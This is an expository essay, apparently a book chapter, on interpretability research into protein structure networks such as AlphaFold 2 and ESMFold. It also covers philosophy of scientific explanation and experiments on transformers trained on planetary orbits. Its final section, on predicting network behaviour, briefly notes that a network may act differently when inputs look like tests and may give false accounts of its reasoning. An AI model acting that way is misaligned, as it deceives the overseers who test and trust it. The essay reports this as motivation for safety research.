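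Lu and colleagues looked for electric charge because oppositely charged residues often face each other across the two strands of a hairpin and help to hold them together. They averaged the sequence vectors of positively charged residues in 200 helical proteins, did the same for negatively charged ones, and took the difference:

v = (average₊ − average₋) ÷ |average₊ − average₋|.

After the first few blocks, the projection of a residue's vector onto v separates positively charged from negatively charged residues almost perfectly. In the pairwise representation, probes for charge start near chance, improve over about the first 15 blocks, and get somewhat worse near the end of the trunk.

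The group then steered helical proteins by pushing one helix of a pair three standard deviations towards positive charge and the other three towards negative, without changing the sequence. Hairpins appeared in all three networks, mostly when the push came in the early blocks. As a control, they steered both strands of real hairpins towards the same charge, and the strands moved about 10 Å further apart. In small proteins, the distance between strands changed smoothly with the strength of the push, so the network seems to treat charge as a quantity rather than a label.

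The predicted strands behave as they would if real charges acted on them. But a network could produce the same result by learning only that opposite charges often sit close together in the PDB, the kind of regularity that direct coupling analysis extracts from K–E pairs. Researchers could distinguish this from a learned model of electrical force by testing whether the effect weakens with distance, or when water surrounds the residues, as the real force does.

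### Distance in the late blocks

For distances, the group fitted a probe to the vector z for each pair of residues:

estimated distance = w·z + b,

where w is a list of fitted weights and b is a constant. They used 400 proteins for fitting and 200 for testing. At the start of the trunk the probe does badly, because the pairwise representation holds little more than positions along the chain. By the late blocks its R² is about 0.9 in all three networks, which means that the squared errors are a tenth as large as the variation in the distances. If the distances had a standard deviation of 10 Å, the typical error would be about 3 Å. That is good enough to recognise the overall layout, but less precise than the structure the network finally produces.

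The pairwise representation was expected to contain distances, because one of AlphaFold 2's training losses rewards predicting them from its final version. The study also shows when this information appears and tests whether later steps use it. When the researchers multiplied the whole pairwise representation by a factor between 0 and 2 just before the structure module, larger factors produced more spread-out proteins and smaller factors more compact ones. They also steered pairs of residues towards a separation of 5.5 Å, the usual spacing across a hairpin, and hairpins formed, most often when they steered the middle and late blocks. They steered by 20 standard deviations, far more than they used for charge. The result shows that the network uses this direction as distance, but under conditions well outside any normal prediction.

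### How much the three networks agree

Two networks can hold the same information in different coordinates, so Lu and colleagues looked for a simple conversion between them. They rescaled the pairwise vectors of two networks and found the rotation that best matched one set to the other. From the early blocks onwards, the converted OpenFold vectors accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in ESMFold's, and those from Boltz-1 accounted for about 75 percent. When the researchers shuffled which pairs of residues corresponded, the match fell to nearly zero.

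Researchers converted activations from one network and patched them into another. Hairpins formed in ESMFold in up to 15 percent of cases with OpenFold's activations and 10 percent with Boltz-1's, compared with 22 percent with ESMFold's own.

This agreement is impressive, but the three networks are not independent. All were trained on PDB structures, and their trunks share a basic design with a sequence track, a pairwise track and triangle updates. SimpleFold, Apple's network without a pairwise representation, would be a harder test, and the paper leaves open whether such networks have the same two stages.

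The definition of success was also lenient. A hairpin counted if two strands of at least two residues each appeared next to each other with a short loop between them. The altered structures had low pLDDT, and some had overlapping atoms or broken chains. The group also ran a program that designs sequences for a given structure, and it found no sequence that would fold into any of the altered shapes. They turned recycling off because, they argued, it changes little in short proteins. Their own check supports this for chains under 100 residues, but they patched proteins of 100 to 400 residues, a range in which ESMFold's predictions kept improving over several passes. Hairpins and helices are also small, local shapes, and nobody has shown that the network assembles a large sheet or packs two domains together in the same two stages.

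### A circuit in ESMFold's trunk

Charge and distance were properties that researchers had chosen to look for. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate properties without such a choice. It is useful because a single number in an activation vector usually responds to several unrelated things, probably because the network has more concepts to represent than numbers to store them in. The autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Leaving out constant terms,

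x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₈₁₉₂d₈₁₉₂.

Here x is the vector for one residue, each d is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of one feature. The autoencoder keeps the 16 largest values of f and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the dictionary until the sums come close to the original vectors. Since only 16 features can be active at once, each tends to correspond to something recognisable, such as one amino acid or a buried strand.

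In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained these dictionaries at five depths of ESMFold's trunk, separately for the sequence and pairwise representations. The sums reproduced 86 to 90 percent of the variation in the sequence representation, so the analysis misses at least a tenth of it. A language model then named 8,567 features based on the residues or pairs that activated each one most strongly. The names passed some basic checks. For features named after a single amino acid, an average of 85 percent of the top residues were of one type, compared with 45 percent for features with structural names. In the pairwise representation, 91 percent of the named features concerned geometry.

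The group also asked how much the trunk adds to the protein language model that feeds it. They fitted probes to the language model's vectors alone, then to those vectors combined with the trunk's features. The scores below are AUROCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Property | Language model alone | With trunk features |
|---|---|---|
| Two residues touch | 0.636 | 0.954 |
| Two paired strands run in the same or opposite directions | 0.873 | 0.959 |
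| Residue binds a metal | 0.978 | 0.992 |
| Residue is in an active site | 0.978 | 0.984 |
| Residue is buried | 0.827 | 0.827 |

The trunk adds a great deal of information about relations between residues but almost none about individual ones. It added nothing about burial, even though there was plenty of room for improvement. The strand result is especially clear because parallel and antiparallel strands are almost exactly the same distance apart, so distance can't reveal their relative direction. The figure for contacts probably exaggerates the difference, because the probe used only the language model's vectors for single residues, and such a model could also hold information about pairs in its attention weights.

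Liu and colleagues next traced which features in one block influence which features in a later one. They gave each link a score,

E(i,j) = fᵢ × (average of ∂gⱼ/∂fᵢ),

where fᵢ is the strength of the earlier feature and gⱼ that of the later one. The average runs over a series of calculations in which all the earlier features rise together from zero to their actual values. If a feature has strength 3 and its average effect on the later feature is 0.5 per unit, the link scores 1.5. The links form a circuit, a map of which features feed into which. About a third of the influence on the pairwise features came from the sequence representation, and only about 6 percent flowed back the other way. This fits the early transfer that patching had revealed.

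A score calculated from slopes can be misleading, so the group also removed earlier features during real predictions. This changed the later feature 1.42 times as much as a control change of matched size and direction. The links are real, but many other changes of the same size would have affected the later feature nearly as much.

Known biochemistry supported about 73 percent of the links. One supported link runs from leucine to contacts between residues far apart along the chain, which makes sense because leucine is hydrophobic and tends to sit in the core, where such residues meet. The rejected links included one from glycine and histidine to disulfide bonds, which only cysteine can form, and one from contacts within a helix to valine, which disfavours helices. The standard for support was fairly generous. A link from exposed acidic residues to long-range contacts counted as supported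 because exposed residues "tend to pair", an explanation so loose that it could fit many links chosen at random.

The features can also predict errors. A probe on the last block's features accounted for 60 percent of the variation in the true accuracy of individual residues and 84 percent of the variation in pLDDT. Features for buried and tightly packed residues were associated with accurate predictions, and features for exposed or flexible ones with inaccurate predictions. Biologists could have guessed most of this, but the features give them a more specific reason to distrust a region than a low pLDDT score does.

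### Shrinking AlphaFold 2's weights

*Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, a July 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Kaustav Mehta, changes the weights and leaves the activations to follow. Each weight table W in the first d Evoformer blocks becomes

W′ = λ × G(W),

where G replaces every weight with a slightly blurred average of its neighbours and λ, usually 0.75, shrinks them all. More than 99 percent of the change is the shrinking. Hence the method is mostly a way of turning down the early blocks, although the blurring had a noticeable effect near the point where predictions began to fail.

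The main test protein was ubiquitin, which has 76 residues. Shrinking up to 20 blocks left the predicted structure within 1 Å of the crystal structure, apart from an unexplained collapse when exactly three blocks were shrunk. The structure broke down between about 22 and 30 blocks, and by 34 it was mostly unfolded. Mehta divided the native contacts into three groups and recorded the depth at which each lost half its contacts. In 84 of 192 settings, all three groups broke, but not all at the same depth. In all 84, the contacts around a short helix and a loop in the later part of the chain broke first. The contacts between the first hairpin and the main helix lasted longest, though in 17 settings they tied with another group. The three groups have the same order of stability in experiments.

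Random changes of the same overall size did not have this effect. They broke the chain in 80 percent of runs, typically in 25 places, while pLDDT could still be as high as 91. Shrinking broke the chain in 18 percent of runs, nearly always at a single stretched bond. Ubiquitin came apart at about the same depth in all five separately trained versions of AlphaFold 2.

The significance of the matching order is less clear. It is the order in which parts of the folded protein lose stability, which, according to the preprint, isn't ubiquitin's folding pathway. Each depth is a separate prediction, so nothing unfolds over time. The residues in the longest-lasting group are also the closest together along the chain. AlphaFold 2 seems to be better at local interactions than at distant ones, and such a network would lose the first hairpin late whether or not it represented stability. Ubiquitin is very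 common in the PDB, so memorisation could also play a part.

The experiments also limited the network to at most 64 sequences from the alignment in each of two inputs, where AlphaFold 2's usual limits are 512 and 5,120. The same shrinking changed the predictions less when the network had more evolutionary information. The preprint doesn't test the normal depth, so its result describes a network given much less of its main evidence than usual.

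The method was tested on only two other proteins, and both show its limits. KaiB, a bacterial clock protein, switches between two folds, and AlphaFold 2 predicts one of them. Across 71,775 altered structures, KaiB lost its predicted fold and never took on the other. This fits Chakravarty and colleagues' finding that AlphaFold 2 relies on memory for such proteins. The five versions of the network produced five different ranges of shapes for α-synuclein, a disordered protein involved in Parkinson's disease. The ranges differed even before any shrinking, which suggests that the training data did not determine what such a protein should look like.

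### Whether anyone has learned new protein science

These studies begin to explain how folding networks compute. Chemical information about residues enters the pairwise table early, the network turns it into distances, and the structure module uses those distances. A person can follow that account, check it by intervening on the network, and use it to predict what some changes will do. But it describes arithmetic in the network's 48 blocks, and a chain in water doesn't build a table of all its distances before it moves. There is no more reason to treat the order of the blocks as a folding pathway than the intermediate structures that Outeiral and colleagues tested. Lu and colleagues note that older simulations also found stages in hairpin formation, with distant parts of the chain attracting each other before the hydrogen bonds form. The resemblance is suggestive, but with only two stages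 to match, it could easily be a coincidence.

The results also leave open whether AlphaFold contains an energy function. Steering shows that charge affects the predicted shape in the right direction, which is some evidence that the network has learned chemistry. But none of the studies found a quantity in the activations that, like energy, falls as a shape becomes more stable.

None of these studies reports a discovery for protein science, meaning a fact read out of a network that biologists didn't know and that an experiment then confirmed. Chemists already knew that opposite charges stabilise hairpins and that leucine gathers in the core. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which names features in Boltz-1 with less computation, calls the motifs it found "well characterised" and cites this as a reason the work carries little risk of misuse. *PairSAE*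 (2026) builds one dictionary for both the sequence and pairwise representations of co-folding models. It found features that respond to ligands, where new knowledge would be valuable for drug design, but couldn't match them to concepts because the ligands in its data had no annotations.

Part of the reason is that researchers trust a feature or a link when it agrees with textbook biochemistry. This is sensible while the tools are new, but it can only confirm what textbooks already contain. Anything new would be among the 27 percent of links that Liu and colleagues couldn't support. Most of those are probably quirks of the network or badly named features, and only laboratory experiments could show which, if any, are real. Researchers can't test the altered hairpins in a laboratory until someone finds sequences that fold into them.

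Features found inside a network can be useful without leading to a discovery. *FoldSAE* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to RFdiffusion, a network that generates new protein backbones, and uses the resulting features to steer its output. This could help a protein designer who has no interest in why the steering works.

Lu and colleagues are hopeful that interpreting trained networks can lead to discoveries, and point out that it has already produced new results in knot theory and a new class of antibiotics. They propose an experiment that could lead to a discovery about proteins. Influenza hemagglutinin, which the virus uses to enter cells, changes shape when its surroundings become more acidic, because some of its residues gain a positive charge. Structure predictors don't take acidity as an input, but a researcher could push those residues along the charge direction and see whether the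 predicted shape changes in the same way. The PDB already holds structures of hemagglutinin, so the network could succeed by having memorized them. A proper test would be to make a prediction for a protein whose acid form nobody has measured, and then check it in a laboratory.

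## Whether an accurate predictor explains anything

Interpretability research on folding networks has not yet revealed a new fact about proteins, so AlphaFold has so far contributed to understanding only through its predictions. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about whether accurately predicting something also explains it. AlphaFold is a good test of their answers because its predictions are excellent and nobody understands most of the computation that produces them.

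### Explanation and prediction as one form

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, 1948) gives the classic argument for treating explanation and prediction alike. On its account, to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the particular conditions that held beforehand. *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of an oar that looks bent where it enters the water. The bent appearance follows from Snell's law, which describes how light changes direction between water and air. Snell's law in turn follows from Maxwell's equations, so a physicist can explain the law as well.

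For Hempel and Oppenheim, a prediction has the same parts as an explanation, and the only difference is whether the person making the deduction already knew about the event. An astronomer deduces next year's eclipse from the laws of motion and the present positions of the earth, moon and sun, and the same kind of deduction explains a past eclipse.

If explaining a fact were just deducing it from a law, AlphaFold would come close to explaining every structure it gets right. Its weights define a fixed rule that turns a sequence and related sequences into a structure. Anyone who counts that rule as a law could deduce the shape of myoglobin from it and call the deduction an explanation.

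Two well-known counterexamples show what is wrong with this. Suppose a flagpole is 10 metres high and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. The length of the shadow is

10 ÷ tan 30° = 17.3 metres,

and the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines explain it. But the formula also works backwards. From a shadow of 17.3 metres anyone can deduce a pole of 10 metres, and the deduction is just as good, yet the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that high. In the other example, a falling barometer reliably predicts a storm. The barometer doesn't cause the storm, since a drop in air pressure causes both, and jamming the needle would not keep the storm away.

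AlphaFold infers a protein's fold from the traces it has left in an alignment of related sequences, much as one can work out a flagpole's height from its shadow. If someone deleted those related sequences from the databases, the protein would fold exactly as before, but AlphaFold's prediction would usually become much less accurate. Much of the evidence AlphaFold uses therefore doesn't explain why the protein folds.

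The comparison is limited because AlphaFold also uses the protein's own sequence, which does cause the fold. When Roney and Ovchinnikov removed the alignment and supplied candidate shapes, the network could still distinguish accurate shapes from inaccurate ones.

Hempel later gave up half of the thesis. In 1965 he still held that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but he no longer insisted that every good prediction could serve as an explanation. Folding theory is consistent with the half he kept. The principle of minimal frustration doesn't predict the structure of any natural protein, but it explains why these proteins fold reliably, and it does predict that evolved sequences should fold more reliably than random ones.

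### Mechanisms

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver pointed out in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000) that biologists rarely explain anything by deducing it from laws. Biologists instead describe mechanisms, which are entities and their activities, organised so that they regularly lead from starting conditions to an end state.

A mechanistic explanation of folding would start with an unfolded chain in water and end with the native state. Its entities would include residues, water molecules, helices and strands, and its activities would include attracting, repelling, twisting and crowding out water. It would also have to specify which activities happen first and which depend on others. AlphaFold supplies the end state. Outeiral and colleagues tested the structures it produces along the way and found that they don't reliably follow the folding pathway.

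A complete description of AlphaFold's mechanism would explain the network's output, but it would not explain how the protein chain folds unless the two processes worked alike.

A mechanist would prefer the Anton simulations, which model the forces between atoms and show the order of events in folding. But even those trajectories did not explain folding until people had analysed them. A perfect simulation that nobody had analysed would explain about as much to a mechanist as AlphaFold does.

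AlphaFold looks much more useful for explaining what a protein does than how it folds. The shape of an enzyme's pocket helps explain why the enzyme speeds up one reaction and not another. For decades, biochemists used crystal structures to give such explanations without knowing how the proteins had folded, and a correct predicted structure works just as well.

### Understanding without a full explanation

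Lawrence and colleagues think the standard set by physics suits biology badly, because living systems have very many parts at several scales, change their behaviour when conditions change, and have properties that are hard to work out from the parts. They borrow an idea from Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software developer, who calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out how it ends is to go through every step. If folding were like that, no compact theory could predict a structure.

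AlphaFold 2's success is good evidence that a protein's folded structure can be predicted without simulating the chain's motion. Physicists look for this kind of shortcut in their equations, and for predicting structure, AlphaFold 2 works better than anything physical theory offers. There may be no such shortcut for predicting the path the chain takes as it folds.

A shortcut can work without anyone understanding it, so Lawrence and colleagues turn to three recent accounts of understanding. Daniel Wilkenfeld treats understanding as compression: the more a person can work out about a subject from a given amount of stored information, the better that person understands it. AlphaFold does well by this measure. It has about 93 million weights and has predicted more than 200 million structures. If each structure had 300 residues, with two backbone angles per residue, the predictions would contain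 1.2 × 10¹¹ numbers, or more than a thousand for every weight. This ratio overstates the compression, because AlphaFold also needs databases with billions of sequences.

People also cannot use the compression directly, because nobody can work through 93 million weights in their head. The Transmitter essay *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* gives the Hodgkin–Huxley equations as an example of compression that people can use. The equations describe a nerve impulse with four variables, few enough for a trained person to imagine the process step by step.

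Henk de Regt's central test of whether scientists understand a theory is whether they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. Folding theory passes, because a chemist can tell without a computer that a charged residue in a protein's core is likely to destabilize it. But the only way to find out what AlphaFold will predict is to run it. Experienced users do have rules of thumb, such as that a low pLDDT often means a disordered stretch, but these are mostly about when to trust the program.

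On Finnur Dellsén's account, to understand something is to grasp a model of what it depends on, and the model is better if it is accurate and covers more of the dependencies. AlphaFold covers almost every natural sequence, which no folding theory does. But its dependencies are partly wrong. Its prediction depends heavily on the protein's evolutionary relatives, which don't affect how the real protein folds, and little or not at all on mutations and temperature, which can unfold it.

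Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), gives opacity a much smaller role than the other three accounts do. She argues that the main obstacle to understanding is a lack of evidence connecting the model with the thing it models. For example, doctors already know that the look of a mole is related to disease, so they can still learn something from an opaque network that recognises skin cancer in photographs. There is no such background evidence for a network said to detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces, so its accuracy would teach us very little about sexual orientation.

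AlphaFold partly passes Sullivan's test, which seems right. Blind trials connect its predictions with real structures, and biologists know why related sequences should carry information about contacts, so a biologist can learn from AlphaFold which residues touch in a protein. But the evidence connecting AlphaFold to how the chain folds is weak, and researchers who have looked for it have mostly found less information about folding than chain length alone provides.

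### Whether the predictions count as knowledge

A prediction can fail to explain anything and still be something that scientists know. Zakharova (2025), a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that AlphaFold forces a choice between three plausible claims:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
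3. Scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque, meaning that no human has it or has any way of getting it.

In support of the first claim, scientists build on structures from the AlphaFold database, usually without checking them in a laboratory. The argument for the second claim is that a good record isn't enough. Astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they have a theory of its orbit, whereas someone who says "my ticket won't win the lottery" is almost certainly right but doesn't know it. Similarly, nobody would give Nobel Prizes to a guru for having a good record of predicting the discoveries that win them.

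Zakharova keeps the first two claims and rejects the third, which requires that AlphaFold has picked up or embodies some general principle of folding and that this hidden principle is part of scientific knowledge. Zakharova relies on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social enterprise and not to anyone's mind. Bird sets three conditions. The outputs must be statements that can be true or false, some process must filter out the false ones, and other scientific work must be able to use the results. AlphaFold's predicted structures meet all three. They state where the atoms are, assessors and laboratories have checked many of them, and drug designers use them.

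The hidden principle is much harder to fit in. Zakharova assumes for the sake of argument that it exists, and leaves open whether it matches the real one or consists of shortcuts. This matters because, if AlphaFold works partly by recognising familiar folds, as the RfaH results suggest, there may be no single principle to count as knowledge. The second claim would then make the first false, since AlphaFold would produce no knowledge at all. That is hard to believe of a system that has predicted so many structures correctly.

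It seems better to weaken the second claim. The paper considers a version in which a prediction can also qualify if it comes from enough data by a method that filters out errors, and rejects it on the grounds that meeting this condition shows only that AlphaFold is reliable. But reliability may be all that knowledge of a structure requires. The lottery comparison doesn't undermine this, because the evidence that a ticket will lose is the same for every ticket in the draw, while AlphaFold's evidence is specific to the protein and its confidence scores vary by residue.

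The opacity may also be weaker than Zakharova assumes. Nobody has shown that humans could never find out what AlphaFold's weights contain, and researchers have already located representations of charge and distance in similar networks. The first version of the paper describes AlphaFold as opaque "at least as of today", which is closer to the paper's own definition of weak opacity, where knowledge is difficult but possible to reach. In that version Zakharova also sets explanation and understanding aside and asks only whether reliable predictions can be knowledge. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows that scientists can know a protein's shape through AlphaFold, but not that they thereby know why the protein has that shape.

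### Folds and folding

Folding researchers tend to put this more bluntly. In a December 2022 opinion piece in PNAS, *Protein folds vs. protein folding*, Chen, Hassan and 22 colleagues argue that AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded structure but not the process of folding. It learned its patterns from structures that had already folded. They compare this with skipping to the last scene of a film, which shows how the story ends but not why.

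On one view, the explanation of folding would come later, as explanations have in physics. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets, Johannes Kepler found three compact laws in the records, and Isaac Newton derived those laws from gravity. Dmitri Mendeleev published his periodic table decades before quantum mechanics explained it. On this view, the Protein Data Bank corresponds to Brahe's observations and AlphaFold to Kepler's laws, and no one has yet found a theory of folding that corresponds to Newton's.

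The comparison with Kepler is generous to AlphaFold in one respect, because Kepler's laws were short and explicit enough for Newton to work from. A physicist who wants to derive AlphaFold's regularities from chemistry first has to find out what they are. In the historical cases, scientists also did find a compact theory. Chen and colleagues admit that biology is far more complex than physics, and Lawrence and colleagues give reasons why biology may never have many laws of that kind.

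They do offer a sample of the sort of explanation they want. A folded chain has to form hydrogen bonds along its backbone, because the parts of it buried inside can no longer bond with water. Helices and sheets are the two regular ways of doing this. A domain the size of the enzyme lysozyme, with 129 residues, has about 10 such pieces, and if each is either a helix or a strand there are only

2¹⁰ = 1,024

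possible combinations, multiplied by the ways in which short loops can connect them. They put the total for a protein domain at no more than about 10,000 arrangements. The argument explains why nature uses so few folds, a question nobody could answer by reading 200 million predicted structures one at a time. It doesn't reveal which of the 10,000 a given sequence will adopt, which is the question AlphaFold answers.

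The two kinds of work can help each other. Schuster (2026), in *Understanding Protein Folding with Machine Learning Models?*, agrees that AlphaFold 2 is too complex and opaque to explain folding directly, and lists four conditions for a method to help scientists understand something. It should integrate information, give scientists new abilities, generate possible explanations and provide actual ones. Schuster reviews published research and finds that AlphaFold 2 has already improved understanding of some questions in protein biology by supplying structures that scientists then use to work out an explanation.

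Researchers have used AlphaFold to study folding itself. FoldPAthreader, for example, combined AlphaFold's structures with its developers' own assumption about evolution. The Transmitter's essay therefore goes too far when it says that AlphaFold "doesn't aid human understanding".

### A transformer that learned orbits

Some philosophers think AlphaFold's accuracy is evidence about more than protein structures. According to the "no miracles" argument, a scientific theory that predicts well must be approximately true, since its success would otherwise be a miracle. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) argue in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* that a version of this argument applies to systems such as AlphaFold 2. On this version, the best explanation of the systems' success may be that they accurately represent critical aspects of the world.

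In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this on planetary motion, where the true theory is known. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, ignoring the small pull of planets on one another. They wrote each system as a sequence of positions and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position from the earlier ones.

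On solar systems it had not been trained on, the network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet would not move.

They then tested whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics in the process. In Newton's theory, a planet's future depends only on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the network had organised its knowledge around this state, it should easily learn other quantities that depend on it. So the group made 100 small datasets, each for a different such quantity, and continued training, or fine-tuned, a separate copy of the network on each. Every copy should then have given similar predictions for orbits in nearly the same state. But predictions often differed for such orbits, and were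 often similar for orbits in very different states.

The most telling quantity was force. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and star and r is the distance between them. The group fine-tuned the network on 1 percent of the true force vectors along the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They repeated the exercise with the size of the force, using thousands of other systems, and ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They did this for five random samples of systems and got five different formulas. One was

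F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

and another was

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

Three of the five didn't contain the distance at all.

The search always returns a formula, and it will return an odd one if the predictions follow no simple rule, so these formulas shouldn't be read as five laws hidden in the network. The result still counts against the network, because a simple method with access to the true state recovered Newton's law in all five samples from the same amount of data.

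A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so the orbits contained little information about one of the quantities in the formula, which could make the test unfair. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the network two force values from each test orbit, leaving only the distance to vary. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal the masses. This network did no better, and the formula this time was F ∝ m₁ ÷ eʳ.

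Results in the same paper suggest that such networks may instead learn only as much about a system as their training task requires. The researchers trained networks on transcripts of Othello, a board game in which each move changes the colour of some pieces, and the networks nearly always predicted legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one.

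Three commercial language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also estimated forces poorly, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training text. The prompt gave them ten examples for each orbit but did not identify the numbers as forces, so the test partly measured whether the models could recognise where a known law applied.

### The same orbits with a different design

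The failure depended on how the group had built the network. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of it to the way the network received positions. Vafa's group had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, random at first, so neighbouring bins started out no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. Training only partly fixed this. A linear probe for position on the published network reached an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a few blurred clouds, which is too inaccurate a representation of distance for the network to discover a law that depends on distance squared.

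Liu and colleagues made three changes. The first was to give the network continuous coordinates. The second was to add noise to the training positions, because small errors grow when a network builds each prediction on the last one. Vafa's group had found that continuous coordinates worked less well than bins, but with the added noise they worked better. With these two changes, the network learned to fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue the curve, which is roughly Kepler's description.

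The third change was to shorten the stretch of the past that the network could see. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give the next position from the last two:

r(t+Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) − GM r(t) Δt² ÷ |r(t)|³.

Here r is now the planet's position relative to the star, M is the star's mass and G is the gravitational constant. Given only a short piece of the orbit, the network could no longer fit an ellipse and learned to represent the force instead.

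This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that transformers can't learn physical laws, but it gives less reason to hope that they will discover unknown ones, because the researchers supplied some of the physics. The simulated planets in the new experiments all orbited a star of the same mass, so the network never had to work out that mass, which two positions don't reveal. The researchers also knew that a short memory would help because Newton's laws are local in time. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a network recovered the law of gravitation from orbits, but only after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion.

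### What the orbits show about AlphaFold

The orbit experiments show that accuracy on new cases, even at 99.99 percent, doesn't establish that a network has learned the law that produced the data. Kepler's ellipses describe all the orbits in Vafa's simulations, so a network could do the task without representing gravity. AlphaFold likewise had to match finished structures, and a network can learn a great deal about those without representing the forces that made them. The no miracles argument still supports a more modest conclusion. AlphaFold's success is good evidence that it represents which residues are close together, and probes of similar networks confirm this.

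The experiments don't rule out that AlphaFold has learned some physics. Its designers gave it continuous coordinates and a good deal of geometry, so it doesn't have the problem with bins. The tests described earlier are more direct evidence, and they suggest that it recognizes plausible backbones well but captures barriers and many side-chain contacts poorly. There is also no equivalent of F ∝ m₁m₂ ÷ r² to look for, because the physics of a protein is a long sum over pairs of atoms, and theorists have been unable to write down its consequences for folding in compact form.

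BioEmu, which predicts stability using AlphaFold 2's internal representation, comes closest to repeating the force test on proteins. But it could have learned most of its physics from its new training data, which contained far more than the 100 examples in each of Vafa's small datasets. A closer parallel would fine-tune AlphaFold on a few hundred stability measurements, compare it with a network trained from scratch, and check whether the fine-tuned model's errors follow the same pattern across unrelated protein families or a different one in each.

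### Epicycles

The Transmitter's essay uses the orbit result to argue that understanding is useful because it carries over to new problems. The essay is responding to the concern that the public may not mind if AI supplies cures without understanding. The US government spends more than $50 billion a year on its two main science agencies and about $200 million on its arts endowment, which the essay takes to mean that the public pays for useful results and not for the beauty of understanding. According to the essay, the orbit network predicts points of light without the principle of gravity, and such a network could never send a rocket to the moon.

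The essay compares such networks with the astronomy of Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century. In his system a planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves on a larger circle around a point near the earth. In its simplest form the planet's position is a sum of two rotations, and later critics liked to point out that one can always add more circles:

position = r₁ (angle ω₁t) + r₂ (angle ω₂t) + …

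Each term is an arrow of length r that turns at a steady speed ω, and the arrows join end to end. With enough arrows, this formula can approximate almost any repeating path, including a square. A good fit is therefore very weak evidence about why the planet moves as it does.

Ptolemy had to choose circles for each planet separately, and the circles for Mars were no help with Jupiter, whereas AlphaFold applies the same weights to every protein and gets most new ones right, so it has found regularities that proteins share. The orbit network also found shared regularities, since it worked on solar systems it had never seen. The essay mentions only the network's accuracy on its training systems, which makes it seem more like a collection of separate fits than it was.

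The essay also says that predictions barely improved when Newton's theory replaced Ptolemy's, but this leaves out Kepler, whose tables were already far more accurate than Ptolemy's. Newton added a single law that covers falling apples, tides and orbits, so people could use it for problems unrelated to the planetary records. A theory of proteins with similar scope would predict from one set of principles what happens at another temperature, after a mutation, or halfway through folding. AlphaFold's accuracy drops sharply on most such problems, and the improvements so far have come largely from new data about each problem.

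### Which questions AlphaFold answers

Whether AlphaFold explains anything depends on the question being asked. Soft Machines counts at least four folding problems, the first of which is structure prediction. The others concern the folding transition, proteins that never fold, and the misfolding involved in diseases such as Alzheimer's. The table lists questions a biologist might ask about one ordinary protein with a single native state.

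| Question | Does AlphaFold answer it? | Other sources of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is its final shape? | Yes, usually, with a useful estimate of its own error | Experiments |
| What will this mutation do to it? | Rarely; the predicted shape often stays the same | Chemical knowledge, Rosetta's energy function, BioEmu for small proteins |
| How fast does it fold? | No | Experiments; rough estimates from chain length or contact order |
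| By what pathway does it fold? | No; running it without an alignment gives hints for a few small proteins | Simulations of small, fast-folding proteins; hydrogen-exchange experiments |
| Why does it have this fold and not another? | No; it can rank candidate shapes but gives no reasons | Folding theory, in general terms only |

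## Training models to predict what a neural network will do

AlphaFold is valuable because it replaces a slow experiment to find a protein's shape. Anyone who has a neural network's weights can run it and see the output, so a behaviour predictor is useful only where running the network isn't enough. A harmful reply may come up once in 10,000 attempts and never appear in testing. A network may behave differently when its input looks like a test, and its explanation of how it reached an answer may be false. Since 2025, several groups have trained models or fitted statistical formulas for such cases. Nearly all of this work concerns language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama.

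### How much understanding to aim for

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a network they need to understand. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older goal of understanding all of it. He compares studying a network's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and understanding its internals to using a debugger, which shows the program's internal state as it runs and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from today's, and argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on them, or at least to give some warning before it fails, if people know why it works.

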